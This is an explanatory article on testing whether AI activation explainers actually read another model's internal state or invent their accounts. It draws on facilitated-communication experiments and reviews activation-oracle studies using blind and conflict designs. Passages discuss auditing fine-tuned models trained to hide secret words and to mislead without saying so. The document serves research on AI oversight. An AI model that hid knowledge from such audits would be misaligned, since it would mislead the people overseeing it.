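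In a second experiment, the researchers offered some participants a chance to win $50 for giving the most random answers. The prize made no difference to overall accuracy, which was 60% with it and 59% without. But participants with a chance at the prize estimated that they had got 52% right, close to perfect randomness, when by the same measure they had got 64%. Without the prize, people's estimates were not significantly too low. Wanting to keep their knowledge out of their answers seems to have made people think they had succeeded.

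Pressure to answer within two seconds made no significant difference either. But answers given in under a second were close to random, perhaps because the correct answer had not yet come to mind.

Wegner and colleagues admit that these results could mean either that people could not control the effect or that the experiments gave them too little help and too little reason to. In *Can we ignore our own knowledge?*, Dunham and Mansfield repeated the random-answer test. They had students write out the instructions in their own words and removed the nine of 70 who had misunderstood them. Students who got easy questions were right 82.5% of the time, and those who got hard ones were right 46.8% of the time. But the scores on the easy questions fell into two clusters, so some people may be able to ignore what they know.

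### Crediting a partner who heard no questions

Wegner and colleagues then added a partner. The two people wore headphones and sat at a keyboard. The participant put two fingers on the "yes" and "no" keys, and the partner rested two fingers on top. The researchers told the participant to sense from tiny muscle movements which key the partner wanted to press, and not to try to answer the questions. The partner was a confederate whose headphones played only question numbers and the prompt "Answer please".

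Afterwards, participants marked on a line how much each of them had influenced the answers, from 0% (all their own) to 100% (all the partner's). The true figure was zero. These are the results of all five experiments:

| Task | Easy questions right | Hard questions right | Influence credited to partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer randomly | 82% | 54% | No partner |
| Answer randomly, some with a prize | 65% | 54% | No partner |
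| Sense the partner's finger movements | 87% | 60% | 36% |
| The same, after a film about FC | 82% | 51% | 41% after a favourable film, 24% after a critical one |
| Sense the partner's answers with or without touch | 93% | 55% | 43% with touch, 32% without |

The participants wrongly thought that the partner had helped to supply the answers, but it was reasonable for them to choose the correct ones. They had to press a key for every question, and a student would expect another student to know that a year does not have 15 months, so the correct answer was the best guess about what the partner would say. In the first experiment with a partner, people who assumed that the partner knew the answers did get more of the easy questions right.

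Most people made this mistake only in part. In that experiment, 13 of the 19 participants thought they had influenced the answers more than the partner had, but nobody rated the partner's influence at zero. Wegner and colleagues acknowledge that a zero rating was a lot to ask of people they had just told to expect faint signals. Burgess's students, most of whom credited Jackie with everything, were much further from the truth. They may have lost track of their part more easily because they were guiding someone else's hand, whereas Wegner's participants pressed the keys with their own fingers.

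The researchers had edited a television documentary into two versions, one that presented FC as widely accepted and one that debunked it. Accuracy did not differ between the two groups, but those who had seen the favourable version gave the partner more credit. They were also more inclined to report feeling a pulse from the partner's finger just before they responded (4.8 on a nine-point scale, against 3.6). The partner had no answer to send, so feeling a signal is poor evidence that there was one.

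Some participants were told that the partner's questions were subliminal, too faint to hear consciously. This should have removed any worry about insulting the partner with a wrong answer, but it changed neither the accuracy of the answers nor how much credit participants gave the partner for them.

Accuracy on the easy questions was not significantly correlated with the credit given to the partner in any of these experiments. People who drew heavily on their own knowledge were about as likely to credit the partner as those who drew on it less. A helper's impression of who is answering is therefore a bad guide to how much the helper is contributing.

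Wegner and colleagues think this happens because people have no direct record of causing an action and have to work out from clues whether they did. Feedback from the muscles is weak, and with two hands on the same keys it is hard to see who moved first, so people rely on their beliefs about who could have done it. Marc Andersen, who studies Ouija sessions, told ScienceNordic that the brain also tends to suppress sensations caused by a person's own actions. For example, people in a cinema notice everyone's popcorn but their own.

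### Knowledge the author did not know they had

Some families trusted facilitated communication (FC) because the messages contained surprising information that the facilitator supposedly could not have known. But a facilitator who honestly denies knowing something may still have supplied it, because people can express knowledge that they think they lack.

Gauchou, Rensink and Fels (2012), in *Expression of nonconscious knowledge via ideomotor actions*, had participants answer general-knowledge questions in two ways. In one, they gave an answer and said whether they knew it or were guessing. In the other, they were blindfolded and rested their fingers on the pointer of a Ouija board, with a partner who seemed to be doing the same. The partner never touched the pointer once the blindfold was on.

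On questions where people said they were guessing, their ordinary answers were right 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance, while their Ouija answers were right 65% of the time. Everyone said they had only followed the pointer. Several had suspected that their partner was a confederate moving it on purpose, because it moved so well.

This is one small experiment, with 21 people in the analysis, and a 15-point gain on yes/no questions is very different from producing a typed conversation. But it weakens the argument from surprise, because it suggests that a message can surprise the person who wrote it even when none of it came from anyone else.

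### What carries over to language models

An AI explainer has no counterpart to involuntary muscle movement, so the pendulum results and the theories about weak muscle feedback do not apply to it. These experiments also cannot show whether a language model has anything like a sense of having produced its own words, but we can call its account authored without knowing that.

People fill gaps from prior knowledge even without physical contact, and this does carry over to AI explainers. In the last of Wegner and colleagues' experiments, 39 participants never touched the partner, who sat nearby facing away from the screen. They were told to imagine being the partner and to sense the answers by empathy. They got 94% of the easy questions right, compared with 92% for participants who touched the partner's fingers. An explainer describing another model's thinking is in a similar position if it gets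 nothing useful from that model. It has a question, a lot of general knowledge and an instruction to answer on someone else's behalf.

An explainer can also fill gaps when it does get some information. Andersen and colleagues (2018), in an abstract quoted in *Articles about the Ideomotor Response and FC*, found that the first letters of a meaningful Ouija answer seem to come at random. Each letter leaves fewer possible words, so the players can more easily predict the rest and unknowingly complete it. Interpretation can also add content. In a 1993 documentary quoted in the former facilitator's post, a mother describes how her daughter, whose father was out, got her board and pointed to the letters IMSNOS. The mother read this as "I miss nose", because the father used to make the girl laugh by wiggling his nose. Much of the message came from the mother's knowledge of the family, whoever chose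 the letters.

We would expect a fluent, confident account from an explainer that had read the source well, but also from one that had guessed well. Sincerity doesn't distinguish the two cases in people, since most of Burgess's students sincerely believed that their typing came from a woman who knew almost none of what they typed. An explainer's untested claim that it is only describing what it found deserves no more weight than the students' belief.

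Telling an explainer to leave out its own knowledge may not work either. Instructions and a cash prize did little to stop Wegner's Harvard students from using theirs. That result may not apply to language models, which developers can retrain in ways that nobody can retrain a facilitator. Researchers would need to test the models themselves to find out whether retraining helps.

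## How to build a blind test for an AI explainer

The screen test of facilitated communication carries over to AI with few changes. The source takes the place of the client, and the explainer takes the place of the facilitator. The experimenter plants a fact in the source and keeps it from the explainer, and this fact replaces the picture behind the screen. In some ways the AI version is easier to run, because researchers can copy a source, teach each copy something different and ask the same question thousands of times without tiring or upsetting anyone.

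Hiding the fact from the explainer is harder than hiding a picture behind a screen. The explainer can still draw on its own training, and it can rebuild the source's text from the activations, which the researchers call text inversion. The planted fact therefore has to be one that the explainer never learned and can't work out from the question or the text.

Facts about made-up people work well. The following experiment and its results are invented. Researchers make up several hundred people and randomly assign each one of ten musical instruments, using each instrument equally often. They then fine-tune the source (train it further) on short biographies of these people. In one, Mira Tolland plays the oboe. Next, the researchers give the source the text "My name is Mira Tolland", copy its activations into the explainer and ask which of the ten instruments this person plays. The text contains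 her name but not her instrument, so reconstructing the text doesn't reveal the answer.

### The five conditions

The researchers can vary what each model has learned about Mira:

| Condition | What the source has learned | What the explainer has learned | Answer if reporting | Answer if authoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | Oboe | Oboe | Oboe | Oboe |
| Blind | Oboe | Nothing about Mira | Oboe | A guess, right one time in ten |
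| Conflict | Oboe | Cello | Oboe | Cello |
| Explainer-only | Nothing about Mira | Cello | The source doesn't know | Cello |
| Empty-source | No activations reach the explainer | Nothing about Mira | There is nothing to read | A guess |

In the matched condition, reporting and authoring lead to the same answer, so a high score is not evidence for one over the other. A high score does show that the procedure works, for example that the explainer understands the question.

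A high score in the blind condition is good evidence of reporting, but a low score is harder to interpret, as it was with facilitators. The conflict condition helps here because an explainer that keeps giving the answer it learned itself is authoring.

Li and colleagues ran a version of the explainer-only condition with invented people whom only the explainer had learned about. A faithful explainer would have scored zero, but theirs scored well above that. This shows that an explainer can author content, but not that it does so when the source has an answer to report. Many explainers never learn to say "I don't know", so one might read "oboe" correctly whenever the source has it and fall back on "cello" only when it finds nothing. The conflict condition would distinguish that explainer from one that says "cello" even when the source has "oboe".

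In the empty-source condition, the explainer gets either no activations or activations from unrelated text. This gives the base rate of each answer. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tried this condition with an activation oracle on topics that Chinese models censor. The oracle sometimes revealed more without activations than with them.

Researchers can create a conflict by training the explainer on a rival biography, putting a rival fact in its prompt, or using stereotypes it already has. Li and colleagues used stereotypes when, for instance, they taught a source that someone called Mohammad Aziz came from France. This takes little effort, but a stereotype is a weaker rival than a fact the explainer has learned, so an explainer that passes might still fail against a stronger rival.

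Whichever way they choose, researchers should mix the conditions in random order and use the same wording throughout. They should also swap the instruments, so that for some people the source has learned "cello" and the explainer "oboe". Otherwise an explainer that tends to name one instrument regardless of what either model learned could seem to be reading or authoring.

### The formal criterion

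Let S be the part of the source's state that a claim is about, in this case whatever the source has learned about Mira's instrument. Let X be everything else the explainer can use, including the question, any text it sees and its own training. Let E be its account. Reporting requires that, for some value x of X, there are two possible states s and s′ for which

P(E | S = s, X = x) ≠ P(E | S = s′, X = x).

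An explainer is reporting only if changing the source's state, and nothing else, changes how often the explainer gives each answer. If it is authoring, those frequencies stay the same. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets the same requirement for models that describe themselves and calls it grounding.

The criterion can also be written as I(E; S | X) > 0. The left side is the conditional mutual information, the average amount by which learning S reduces uncertainty about E for someone who already knows X. With ten equally likely instruments, an explainer that always reads correctly scores log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and one that always authors its answer scores zero.

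In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) apply the same quantity to a model's written reasoning, but there a value near zero is good, because it means the prompt adds almost nothing to what the reasoning already reveals about the answer. They also want the answer to depend causally on the reasoning, and they point out that establishing this requires changing the reasoning and seeing what happens, not just reading transcripts. For the same reason, the experimenter has to set S rather than just observe that accounts and states tend to agree, since the two models may simply share knowledge from training.

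The criterion is only a minimum. An explainer that answered "cello" whenever the source had learned "oboe", and vice versa, would meet the criterion but always be wrong. Researchers therefore need to measure accuracy as well.

The planted fact must also change the account through the source's state. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, a LessWrong post, describes how planting a fact might change the state and also change the account by a separate route. Suppose researchers teach the source about Mira and then build the explainer from a copy of the fine-tuned model. The explainer will answer "oboe" because it has learned the biography itself. If the researchers plant "flute" instead, the answer will change to "flute", and it will look as though the explainer is reading the source's state.

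When the explainer is a separate model, researchers can avoid this problem by building it from a copy made before the planting. This isn't possible when a model describes itself, because any training changes both the state and the model describing it. The explainer may also get its answer from the source's own words. If the source has just written that it practises the oboe every morning, the explainer may only be recovering that sentence. Lindsey rules this out by requiring internality, which means that the description must not depend on what the model has already written. In the Mira experiment, the researchers can meet this requirement by taking the activations before the source has written anything.

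### Why the input cannot be the only thing that varies

The criterion runs into a problem with ordinary language models, because a model's activations follow entirely from its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its input. Models pick words at random when they write, but each word becomes part of the input for the next step. So if the weights stay the same and X includes the full input, S can have only one value. There is no second state s′ to compare it with, and I(E; S | X) is zero for every explainer, even a perfect one.

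Leaving the text out of X doesn't solve the problem, because an account based only on the rebuilt text can then vary with the text, just as the state can.

The test therefore has to keep the text the same and vary something else, such as the source model's weights. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used three copies of each source model, each fine-tuned to hint at a different secret word without saying it. All three copies got the same prompt, which contained none of the words. The explainer's accounts of each copy included that copy's word far more often than another copy's. An explainer that only rebuilt the prompt could not have told the copies apart.

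Researchers can also change a model's internal state directly. In Lindsey's concept injection method, they record the activation pattern associated with a concept and add it to the model's activations while the model processes unrelated text. The weights and the text stay the same, and the researchers know exactly what they added.

A third option is to vary earlier text that the explainer doesn't see. Jakkli and colleagues gave a model complete maths problems and versions with some of the information missing. They took neutral phrases that appeared in its answers to both, such as "That means we only need to", and gave the oracle only the activations for those words. The words were identical, but the problems that led to them were different. This test is easy to set up because it needs no fine-tuning. Success would be harder to interpret, though, because activations can carry traces of earlier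 text, and an explainer might recover that text instead of how the source interpreted it.

Activations can also give an observer new information when the text already determines the answer. For example, a request to multiply two long numbers determines the product, but an observer who can't do the multiplication would still gain from seeing activations in which the source has already done it. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) measures this gain with usable information, which depends on what an observer with limited computing power can predict. Unlike ordinary mutual information, it doesn't fall to zero just because the network is deterministic.

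A practical test counts only how much the explainer outscores a text-only baseline, which is a model that sees the text but not the activations. If the baseline is a much weaker model, the explainer may score higher because it reasons better about the text, so the fairest baseline is usually the model the researchers built the explainer from.

### From a score to a reading rate

Suppose that in the blind condition the explainer gets 28 of 100 people right. Some of those answers will be lucky guesses. If it reads the instrument in a share r of trials and otherwise picks among k equally likely answers, its accuracy p will be

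p = r + (1 − r)/k, which gives r = (p − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k).

With p = 0.28 and k = 10, r is 0.18/0.9, or 0.2. The explainer read the instrument for about 20 people and guessed for the other 80. It got 8 of those guesses right by luck, which is more than a quarter of its 28 correct answers.

The guessing term is correct even if the explainer favors some instruments when it guesses. Because the researchers assigned the instruments at random and in equal numbers, an explainer that always answered "piano" would also be right a tenth of the time. But the formula treats reading as all or nothing. If an explainer always narrowed the instrument down to five and then guessed among them, it would score 20%, and the formula would give a reading rate of 11%, even though the explainer never read the instrument itself.

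With a hundred trials, the 95% range for the accuracy runs from about 19% to 37%, so the reading rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. Asking about Mira in five different ways would narrow this range less than asking about five people, because the five answers about Mira would probably be right or wrong together.

Now suppose that the researchers train the explainer on rival biographies and run 100 conflict trials:

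| Answer given | Number of trials |
|---|---|
| The instrument the source learned | 22 |
| The instrument the explainer learned | 62 |
| One of the other eight instruments | 16 |

The last row shows how much the explainer guessed. Neither model had learned those eight instruments for the person in question, so the explainer must have guessed them, about twice each. If it guessed the other two instruments equally often, two of the 22 answers that matched the source were guesses, as were two of the 62 that matched the explainer's own training. It would then have reported in 20 trials, answered from its own knowledge in 60 and guessed in 20.

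The reading rate is the same as in the blind condition, but the conflict trials also show what the explainer does when it isn't reading. If it behaved the same way in the matched condition, it would get 82 of 100 right: 20 by reading, 60 from its own knowledge and 2 by luck. Someone who saw only that score might reasonably think it was reading well.

Failures can also put an upper limit on the reading rate. Suppose the researchers repeat the blind test with made-up instruments, so that a lucky guess is practically impossible, and the explainer gets none of 60 right. If its reading rate were r, the chance of this would be (1 − r)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when r is 4.9%. The researchers can therefore be 95% confident that the reading rate is below about 5%. When every trial fails, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately this limit.

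A score of zero would mean something different with the ten real instruments. An explainer that only guessed should get about 6 of 60 right and would get none right in only about one experiment in 560, so a zero would suggest a fault in the scoring or an explainer that avoids the right answer. The second is a real possibility, since *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) found that oracles trained on a source with a secret word often became worse at naming that particular word.

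Made-up answers also have a drawback, because an explainer might detect that Mira plays something unfamiliar but be unable to produce a name it has never seen. Assigning real words at random avoids this problem but allows some lucky guesses, which the formula can correct for.

### Checking that the information is there

A low reading rate is evidence against the explainer only if the source has the information. The simplest positive control is to ask the source directly, before the main test, which instrument Mira plays. Researchers can then keep only the people for whom it answers correctly. Otherwise, they will count some facts the source never learned as failures of the explainer. In the test with no hits in 60 trials, if the source had learned only half the facts, only 30 trials would have been informative, and the upper limit on the reading rate would be about 10% instead of 5%.

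A correct answer from the source doesn't guarantee that the fact is present in the activations the explainer gets. The source might work out Mira's instrument only when asked about it, and the text "My name is Mira Tolland" contains no such question. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) met a related difficulty in *Activation Oracles*. Their sources correctly answered over 80% of open questions about invented people but did little better than chance when the same questions required a yes or no. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the activations may not have encoded the facts robustly, which makes it hard to know what score a perfect explainer would have reached.

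Researchers can look for the fact in the activations with a probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict the fact from them. They would train it on some of the made-up people and test it on others, which requires many people per instrument. Karvonen and colleagues couldn't use a probe because their dataset often had only three to five people who shared an attribute.

A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. Bersia and Gaintseva trained each of their sources to hide a single word, and their probes identified the hidden words almost perfectly. But activations from the same fine-tuned copies appeared in both the training and the test data, so a probe could have learned to recognize each copy by some other difference, without detecting the word. As a further check, Bersia and Gaintseva took the average difference between the activations of the fine-tuned and original models and passed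 it through the source's output layer, which turns activations into scores for words. If the hidden word ranks high, the difference is related to that word and doesn't merely identify the copy.

A probe that succeeds where the explainer fails shows that the explainer missed information in the activations. A failed probe is less useful, because the activations might still hold the fact in a form too complicated for a simple classifier.

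The explainer needs its own control. Researchers can give the source a text that plainly states that a person plays the oboe and check whether the explainer can name the instrument. If it can't, its failure in the blind condition may have nothing to do with planted knowledge.

### Fixing the answers and scoring them blind

Researchers should write down the answers, the wording of the questions, the activations they will use and the main measure before running the test, because a loose description can easily look like a success afterward. If the explainer writes that Mira "enjoys expressive music with a reedy quality", someone who knows the answer is "oboe" may be tempted to count it. Torrielli and colleagues used a pilot experiment to choose their main signal for two of their datasets before the main runs, and treated the other signals as exploratory.

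If researchers try many prompts and report only the best one, an explainer that only guesses can appear to be reading. Guessing averages 10% in the instrument test, but the best of ten prompts, each tried on 100 people, will typically score about 15%. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the prompt with one set of people and testing it on another.

When the answer is one of ten words, a computer can score it by looking for the word. Free descriptions usually need a judge, often another language model. The judge shouldn't know which condition an account came from or what the explainer had learned. Torrielli and colleagues' judge saw each account on its own, without the transcript. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) warn in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that language models are noisy judges of open-ended answers.

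Researchers can test a judge on cases where they know the right verdict. Denamganaï did this with pairs of accounts before using a judge to decide whether an edit had changed an account's meaning. The judge labeled identical accounts the same 97.5% of the time and heavily altered ones different every time. Some tests don't need a judge. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses stories and marketplace scenes made by filling slots in a fixed template, so a program can work out what each activation should contain.

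Strict and lenient scoring measure different things, so both are worth reporting. Bersia and Gaintseva counted exact matches separately from close associates of the hidden word. Lenient scoring makes lucky hits more likely. If "a woodwind instrument" counts as correct for the oboe, it also counts for the flute and the clarinet, which raises the chance of a lucky hit well above one in ten. Long accounts have the same effect, because an account that mentions five of the ten instruments will include the right one half the time by chance.

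To estimate how often accounts are marked correct by luck, the researchers shuffle the answer key. They score Mira's account against somebody else's instrument, do the same for everyone else, and calculate the share of accounts that still count as correct. The score with the unshuffled key has to be higher than that share.

Yes/no questions have a different weakness, which is that a bias toward one answer can hide an explainer's response to the state. Bauer and colleagues found that some oracles answered "no" to almost everything, which gave an accuracy of 50% on one task. But the oracles tended to assign a higher probability to "yes" when "yes" was right. The area under the curve (AUC), which doesn't depend on the cut-off between "yes" and "no", was 0.83, meaning that a randomly chosen "yes" case got a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case 83% of the time. An explainer like this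 does respond to the state, so researchers should look at the probabilities when they can.

To compare an explainer with a text-only baseline, researchers should ask both about the same people. Some questions are easier than others, and using the same ones prevents this from favouring either model. Suppose the invented blind test gives these results:

| | Baseline right | Baseline wrong |
|---|---|---|
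| Explainer right | 3 | 25 |
| Explainer wrong | 7 | 65 |

The explainer got 28 right and the baseline got 10. The 68 people on whom both succeeded or both failed don't help distinguish the two models, so McNemar's test, which Li and colleagues used, uses only the other 32. If the activations made no difference, those 32 would split roughly evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 25 to 7 would happen only about 0.2% of the time. Researchers who make many such comparisons should require stronger evidence from each one, because some will look impressive by luck. With ten comparisons, a common correction lowers the usual 5% threshold to 0.5%.

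### Objections to blind tests of AI

Explainers usually train on activations from one unmodified model, so activations from a model with planted facts are unfamiliar to them. An explainer might read ordinary activations well and guess only when the input is unfamiliar. Lindsey acknowledges a similar limitation of concept injection, which puts a model in a situation unlike anything in its training or normal use.

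An explainer can sometimes read activations from unfamiliar models. The oracles that Karvonen and colleagues tested had never trained on fine-tuned models but still recovered some planted facts. Researchers can also check within an experiment whether fine-tuning has made the activations unreadable in general, by asking the explainer for the person's name as well as the instrument. If it gets the names right and the instruments wrong, the activations are still at least partly readable.

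The objection is harder to answer for rates. An explainer that authors 60% of its answers about a modified source might author fewer about the model it trained on, and a blind test of the modified source can't show whether it does. This matters less to someone who wants to audit fine-tuned models, since they need an explainer that works on modified models.

Planting can also make a test too easy, because narrow fine-tuning may leave patterns in the activations that are unusually simple to read. Some of the sources that Karvonen and colleagues tested were therefore trained on data that was 90% ordinary chat. Li and colleagues suggest a more natural way to create a difference in knowledge: using models whose training data ends on different dates, so that one model's data covers recent events that the other's doesn't. Researchers can also choose questions closer to what an auditor would ask.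 *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tests whether NLAs can reveal that a hint misled a model or that the model made something up without saying so.

Another objection is that reading always requires some background knowledge. A doctor who reports a fracture from an X-ray is using years of training, but nobody would accuse the doctor of making the fracture up. Similarly, an explainer that finds "oboe" in the activations and writes that Mira plays a woodwind instrument has added something, but the addition seems harmless.

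*Faithful Activation Verbalization*, a 2026 paper on reducing hallucination in these tools, uses two models. The first describes the activation without access to the question, and the second answers the question from that description alone. Anyone can then check whether the answer was in the description or the second model inferred it. But the first model is also a language model, so it could still include its own guesses in the description.

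A conflict condition can also show whose background knowledge the explainer used. Suppose the researchers teach the source that Mira plays the oboe and, in separate documents, that the oboe is a brass instrument. They ask the explainer what family Mira's instrument belongs to. "Woodwind" suggests that the explainer read the instrument from the source and supplied the family itself, while "brass" suggests that the family came from the source too. The researchers would first have to check that the source itself answers "brass", since a model can learn two facts without combining them.

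The explainer's answer "woodwind" is correct about oboes but misreports what this source believes. Whether that is a fault depends on what the reader wants to know. It is a problem for an auditor trying to find out what a model believes, because the explainer has substituted its own better knowledge.

It may also be unfair to judge an explainer on single facts when it is better at identifying general themes. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) tests explainers that read activations from a different family of models and finds that they do better on overall meaning than on precise facts. An explainer that can't name Mira's instrument might still correctly report that the source is thinking about music or is suspicious of the user.

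This is a good reason not to draw conclusions about themes from a test of facts, but researchers can test themes in the same way. They could train ten copies of a source on ten themes, such as risky financial advice or bad medical advice, and give every copy the same neutral prompt. A judge who doesn't know which copy produced the activations would match each account to one of the ten themes. Random guesses would be right a tenth of the time, and the formula for the reading rate would apply as before.

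Such a test would also work against vague accounts, which are common. Jakkli and colleagues had a language model classify an oracle's answers about a model's reasoning, and it marked about half of them as vague or generic. An account that fits all ten themes can't help the judge choose between them, so it would score no better than a guess. Passing the test would justify some trust in an explainer's general description of what a source is thinking about, but not in any name, number or reason it adds.

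## Tests with knowledge that only one of the two models has

Much of the evidence from blind and conflict tests of AI explainers comes from three kinds of activation verbaliser: Patchscopes, latent interpretation tuning (LIT) and activation oracles. All three copy activations from the source into a second language model, which continues a text or answers a question as if the activations were part of its input.

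### How one model reads another's activations

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces one activation for every token. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each activation is a list of 4,096 numbers.

Patchscopes needs no training if the two models are copies of the same one. Suppose the source's input ends with "the United States". The researcher copies the last token's activation at, say, layer 15. The researcher then gives the verbaliser an unfinished phrase, such as "The official currency of x", and replaces the activation at x with the copied one. The verbaliser continues the phrase as if x were whatever the copied activation represents. If this works, it writes "the dollar".

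Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced LIT in *LatentQA*. LIT copies the activations of all the tokens, not just one, and trains the verbaliser to answer questions about them. The training examples come from conversations in which the source had instructions to behave a certain way, such as talking like a pirate. The verbaliser gets a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" along with activations from the conversation.

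This training may encourage authoring. Bauer and colleagues looked at the examples and concluded that many of the answers would be hard to retrieve from the activations. A verbaliser that has to answer anyway may learn to guess.

Karvonen and colleagues developed activation oracles from LIT and trained them on about a million more varied examples. In most examples, the oracle gets activations from one or more tokens and must predict the words just before or after them. Others are yes/no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive.

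Karvonen and colleagues also changed how the activations go in. They don't overwrite the oracle's own activation h. They add the source's activation v to it, after rescaling v to the length of h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

For example, if h has length 5 and v has length 200, the oracle gets a vector of length 5 in the direction of v. With overwriting at the same layer, the oracle's activations grew about 100,000-fold during training.

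Researchers usually build the verbaliser from the same model as the source, because reading a different model's activations is much harder. When Li and colleagues had Ministral read Llama's activations, LIT's score on questions about currencies fell from 79% to 0%. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* had more success across models, but a verbaliser from the source's own family was still clearly better on facts. The drawback of using the same model is that both copies know almost exactly the same things.

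### When both models know the answer

Li and colleagues, who presented their study at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, started with factual questions from earlier work on Patchscopes and LIT. Both models know these facts, so this is a matched condition. The table gives the percentage of right answers for Llama:

| Question | Number of questions | Patchscopes | LIT | Text only | Rebuilt text |
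|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 128 | 31 | 79 | 82 | 82 |
| Country a food comes from | 36 | 21 | 45 | 58 | 59 |
| Position an athlete plays | 1,344 | 41 | 66 | 59 | 58 |
| Sport an athlete plays | 1,088 | 73 | 84 | 76 | 76 |
| Company behind a product | 864 | 32 | 67 | 67 | 68 |
| Constellation of a star | 176 | 28 | 41 | 43 | 42 |
| Average of the six | | 38 | 64 | 64 | 64 |

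In the "text only" column, an ordinary Llama received the source's text but no activations. In the last column, it received only a version of the text that another model had rebuilt from the activations.

The equal averages are a little misleading, because the 36 questions about food count as much as the 1,344 about athletes' positions. If every question counted equally, LIT would get 71% and the text-only model 66%. The difference comes from the questions about athletes, where LIT's lead is statistically significant. Perhaps the source had already recalled the athlete's sport and LIT read it, but the lead is weak evidence of this. The scoring favours LIT, because an answer had to appear within the first 20 tokens, and LIT has learned to answer briefly while an ordinary chat model may still be introducing its answer at that point. With Ministral, the text-only model beat LIT on the same question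 about sports, 83% to 78%.

The rebuilding experiment shows how much text a verbaliser could recover. Li and colleagues' model reproduced the source's text almost word for word from the activations of all the tokens, but from a single activation it often recovered the gist but not the names. One reconstruction of "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" was "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". The model had recovered that a team moved to a stadium in 2005, but filled in the name of a different, famous stadium.

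Llama still answered about 30% of the questions correctly from these poor reconstructions, each built from one activation. Patchscopes answered about 10% correctly when it had one activation from the same layer and a single try. Its scores in the table are higher because there it had one try for each layer of the verbaliser. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* reports a similar result with newer tools. A small model rebuilt the text and a second model answered from it, and together they did better than verbalisers matched to the larger models under study.

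Rebuilding the text could be enough to produce these scores, but that doesn't prove LIT or Patchscopes works this way. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, by Jakkli and colleagues, gives a further reason to suspect that activation oracles rebuild the text. Most of an oracle's training consists of predicting the words near an activation, so it has had the most practice at paraphrasing those words.

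### People whom only the source knows

Li and colleagues created PersonaQA, a set of 72 invented people, to separate the two models' knowledge. Each person has a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. The researchers had language models write 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, then fine-tuned the source model on these texts.

There are three versions. In the original, the facts fit the names, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes biryani and cricket. In the shuffled version, he comes from France and likes Argentine barbecue and skiing. In the fantasy version, everything is made up, and Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

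The source then read only "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and the verbaliser had to name his country and tastes. This is how often LIT gave the right country with Llama:

| What the source had learned | What the verbaliser knew | Condition | LIT's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that fit the names | Which names are common where | Close to matched | 72% |
| Shuffled facts | Which names are common where | Conflict | 3% |
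| Made-up facts | Nothing relevant | Blind | 0% |

All three rows used the same verbaliser. If it had been reading the country from the source, shuffling the facts should have made little difference, because it would have read a different country from the source instead.

In the conflict condition, Li and colleagues gave LIT activations from the source that had learned the shuffled facts. LIT named the country that fitted the person's name 94% of the time, giving answers like "Pakistan" when the source had learned "France". Names are a weaker clue to people's tastes, so the effect was smaller there, but LIT's answers still matched the stereotype more often than they matched what the source had learned (36% against 8% for sports, and 17% against 3% for food).

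Oddly, LIT gave the stereotypical country 94% of the time when the source had learned something else, but only 72% of the time when the source had learned that same country. If agreement between the models had any effect, it should have raised the rate. Differences of 20 points in these experiments can evidently have causes other than reading the source, though a fall from 72% to 3% is far larger.

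The Ministral results are a good argument for running a conflict condition. On the original facts, LIT named the right country for every person, while the text-only baseline scored 3% because the chat model often declined to answer or wrote too much before answering. That gap alone would suggest that LIT read the source almost perfectly. But LIT scored 1% on the shuffled facts, so it had been guessing from the names.

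On the shuffled facts, most of Patchscopes' apparent success with sports and board games comes from its many tries. When Li and colleagues gave a text-only model the same number of tries, it got 19% on both, while Patchscopes got 24% on sports and 27% on board games. Patchscopes is also unstable. Its average on the factual questions rose from 38% to 49% when Li and colleagues ran the computations one after another instead of in parallel.

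A conflict can also come from the question. Li and colleagues added false hints to some of the factual questions, for example that the official currency "must be" some wrong currency, and LIT's accuracy dropped noticeably. The verbalisers were more likely to reject a false hint about a well-known country such as the United States than one about Ukraine, which suggests that they were relying on their own knowledge. Harmless changes of wording also lowered LIT's accuracy, but only by about four points on average.

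### People whom only the verbaliser knows

The verbaliser may have scored 0% on made-up facts because it had never seen words like "Veloria" and couldn't produce them. Li and colleagues also made a larger fantasy set, with 200 people and at most ten possible answers to each question, to get enough data to train a probe. They taught the source about all 200 people and the verbaliser about 160 of them, then tested the verbaliser on the other 40. This was still a blind condition, but the verbaliser now knew the possible answers.

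LIT's average over the six questions rose to 24%. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that a verbaliser may need to share the source's knowledge before it can describe that knowledge. But part of the rise must be luck. Guessing among ten equally common answers gives 10%, and if some answers are more common than others, a verbaliser that has learned which ones will do better.

They then reversed the arrangement in an explainer-only condition. The source was now an ordinary Llama with no training on these people, and the verbaliser had been trained on them. LIT averaged 27%, and Patchscopes, with its many tries, averaged 37%. The two LIT scores aren't strictly comparable, because the verbaliser had now been trained on the names. But every right answer in the reversed test came from the verbaliser's training or from luck, since the source had no information about these people.

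A verbaliser that must always choose an answer will sometimes be right by chance. It's more worrying that these verbalisers named a favourite food at all when the source had no information about it. A user could not have told such an answer from a real reading.

### Was there anything to read?

The low scores on shuffled and made-up facts count against the verbalisers only if the activations contained the facts. To check that the source had learned the made-up facts, Li and colleagues had it complete sentences such as "Gravos Brixuna is from". Its recall ranged from 50% for board games to 92% for music. So the source had the knowledge, but the activations from "My name is Gravos Brixuna" did not necessarily contain it.

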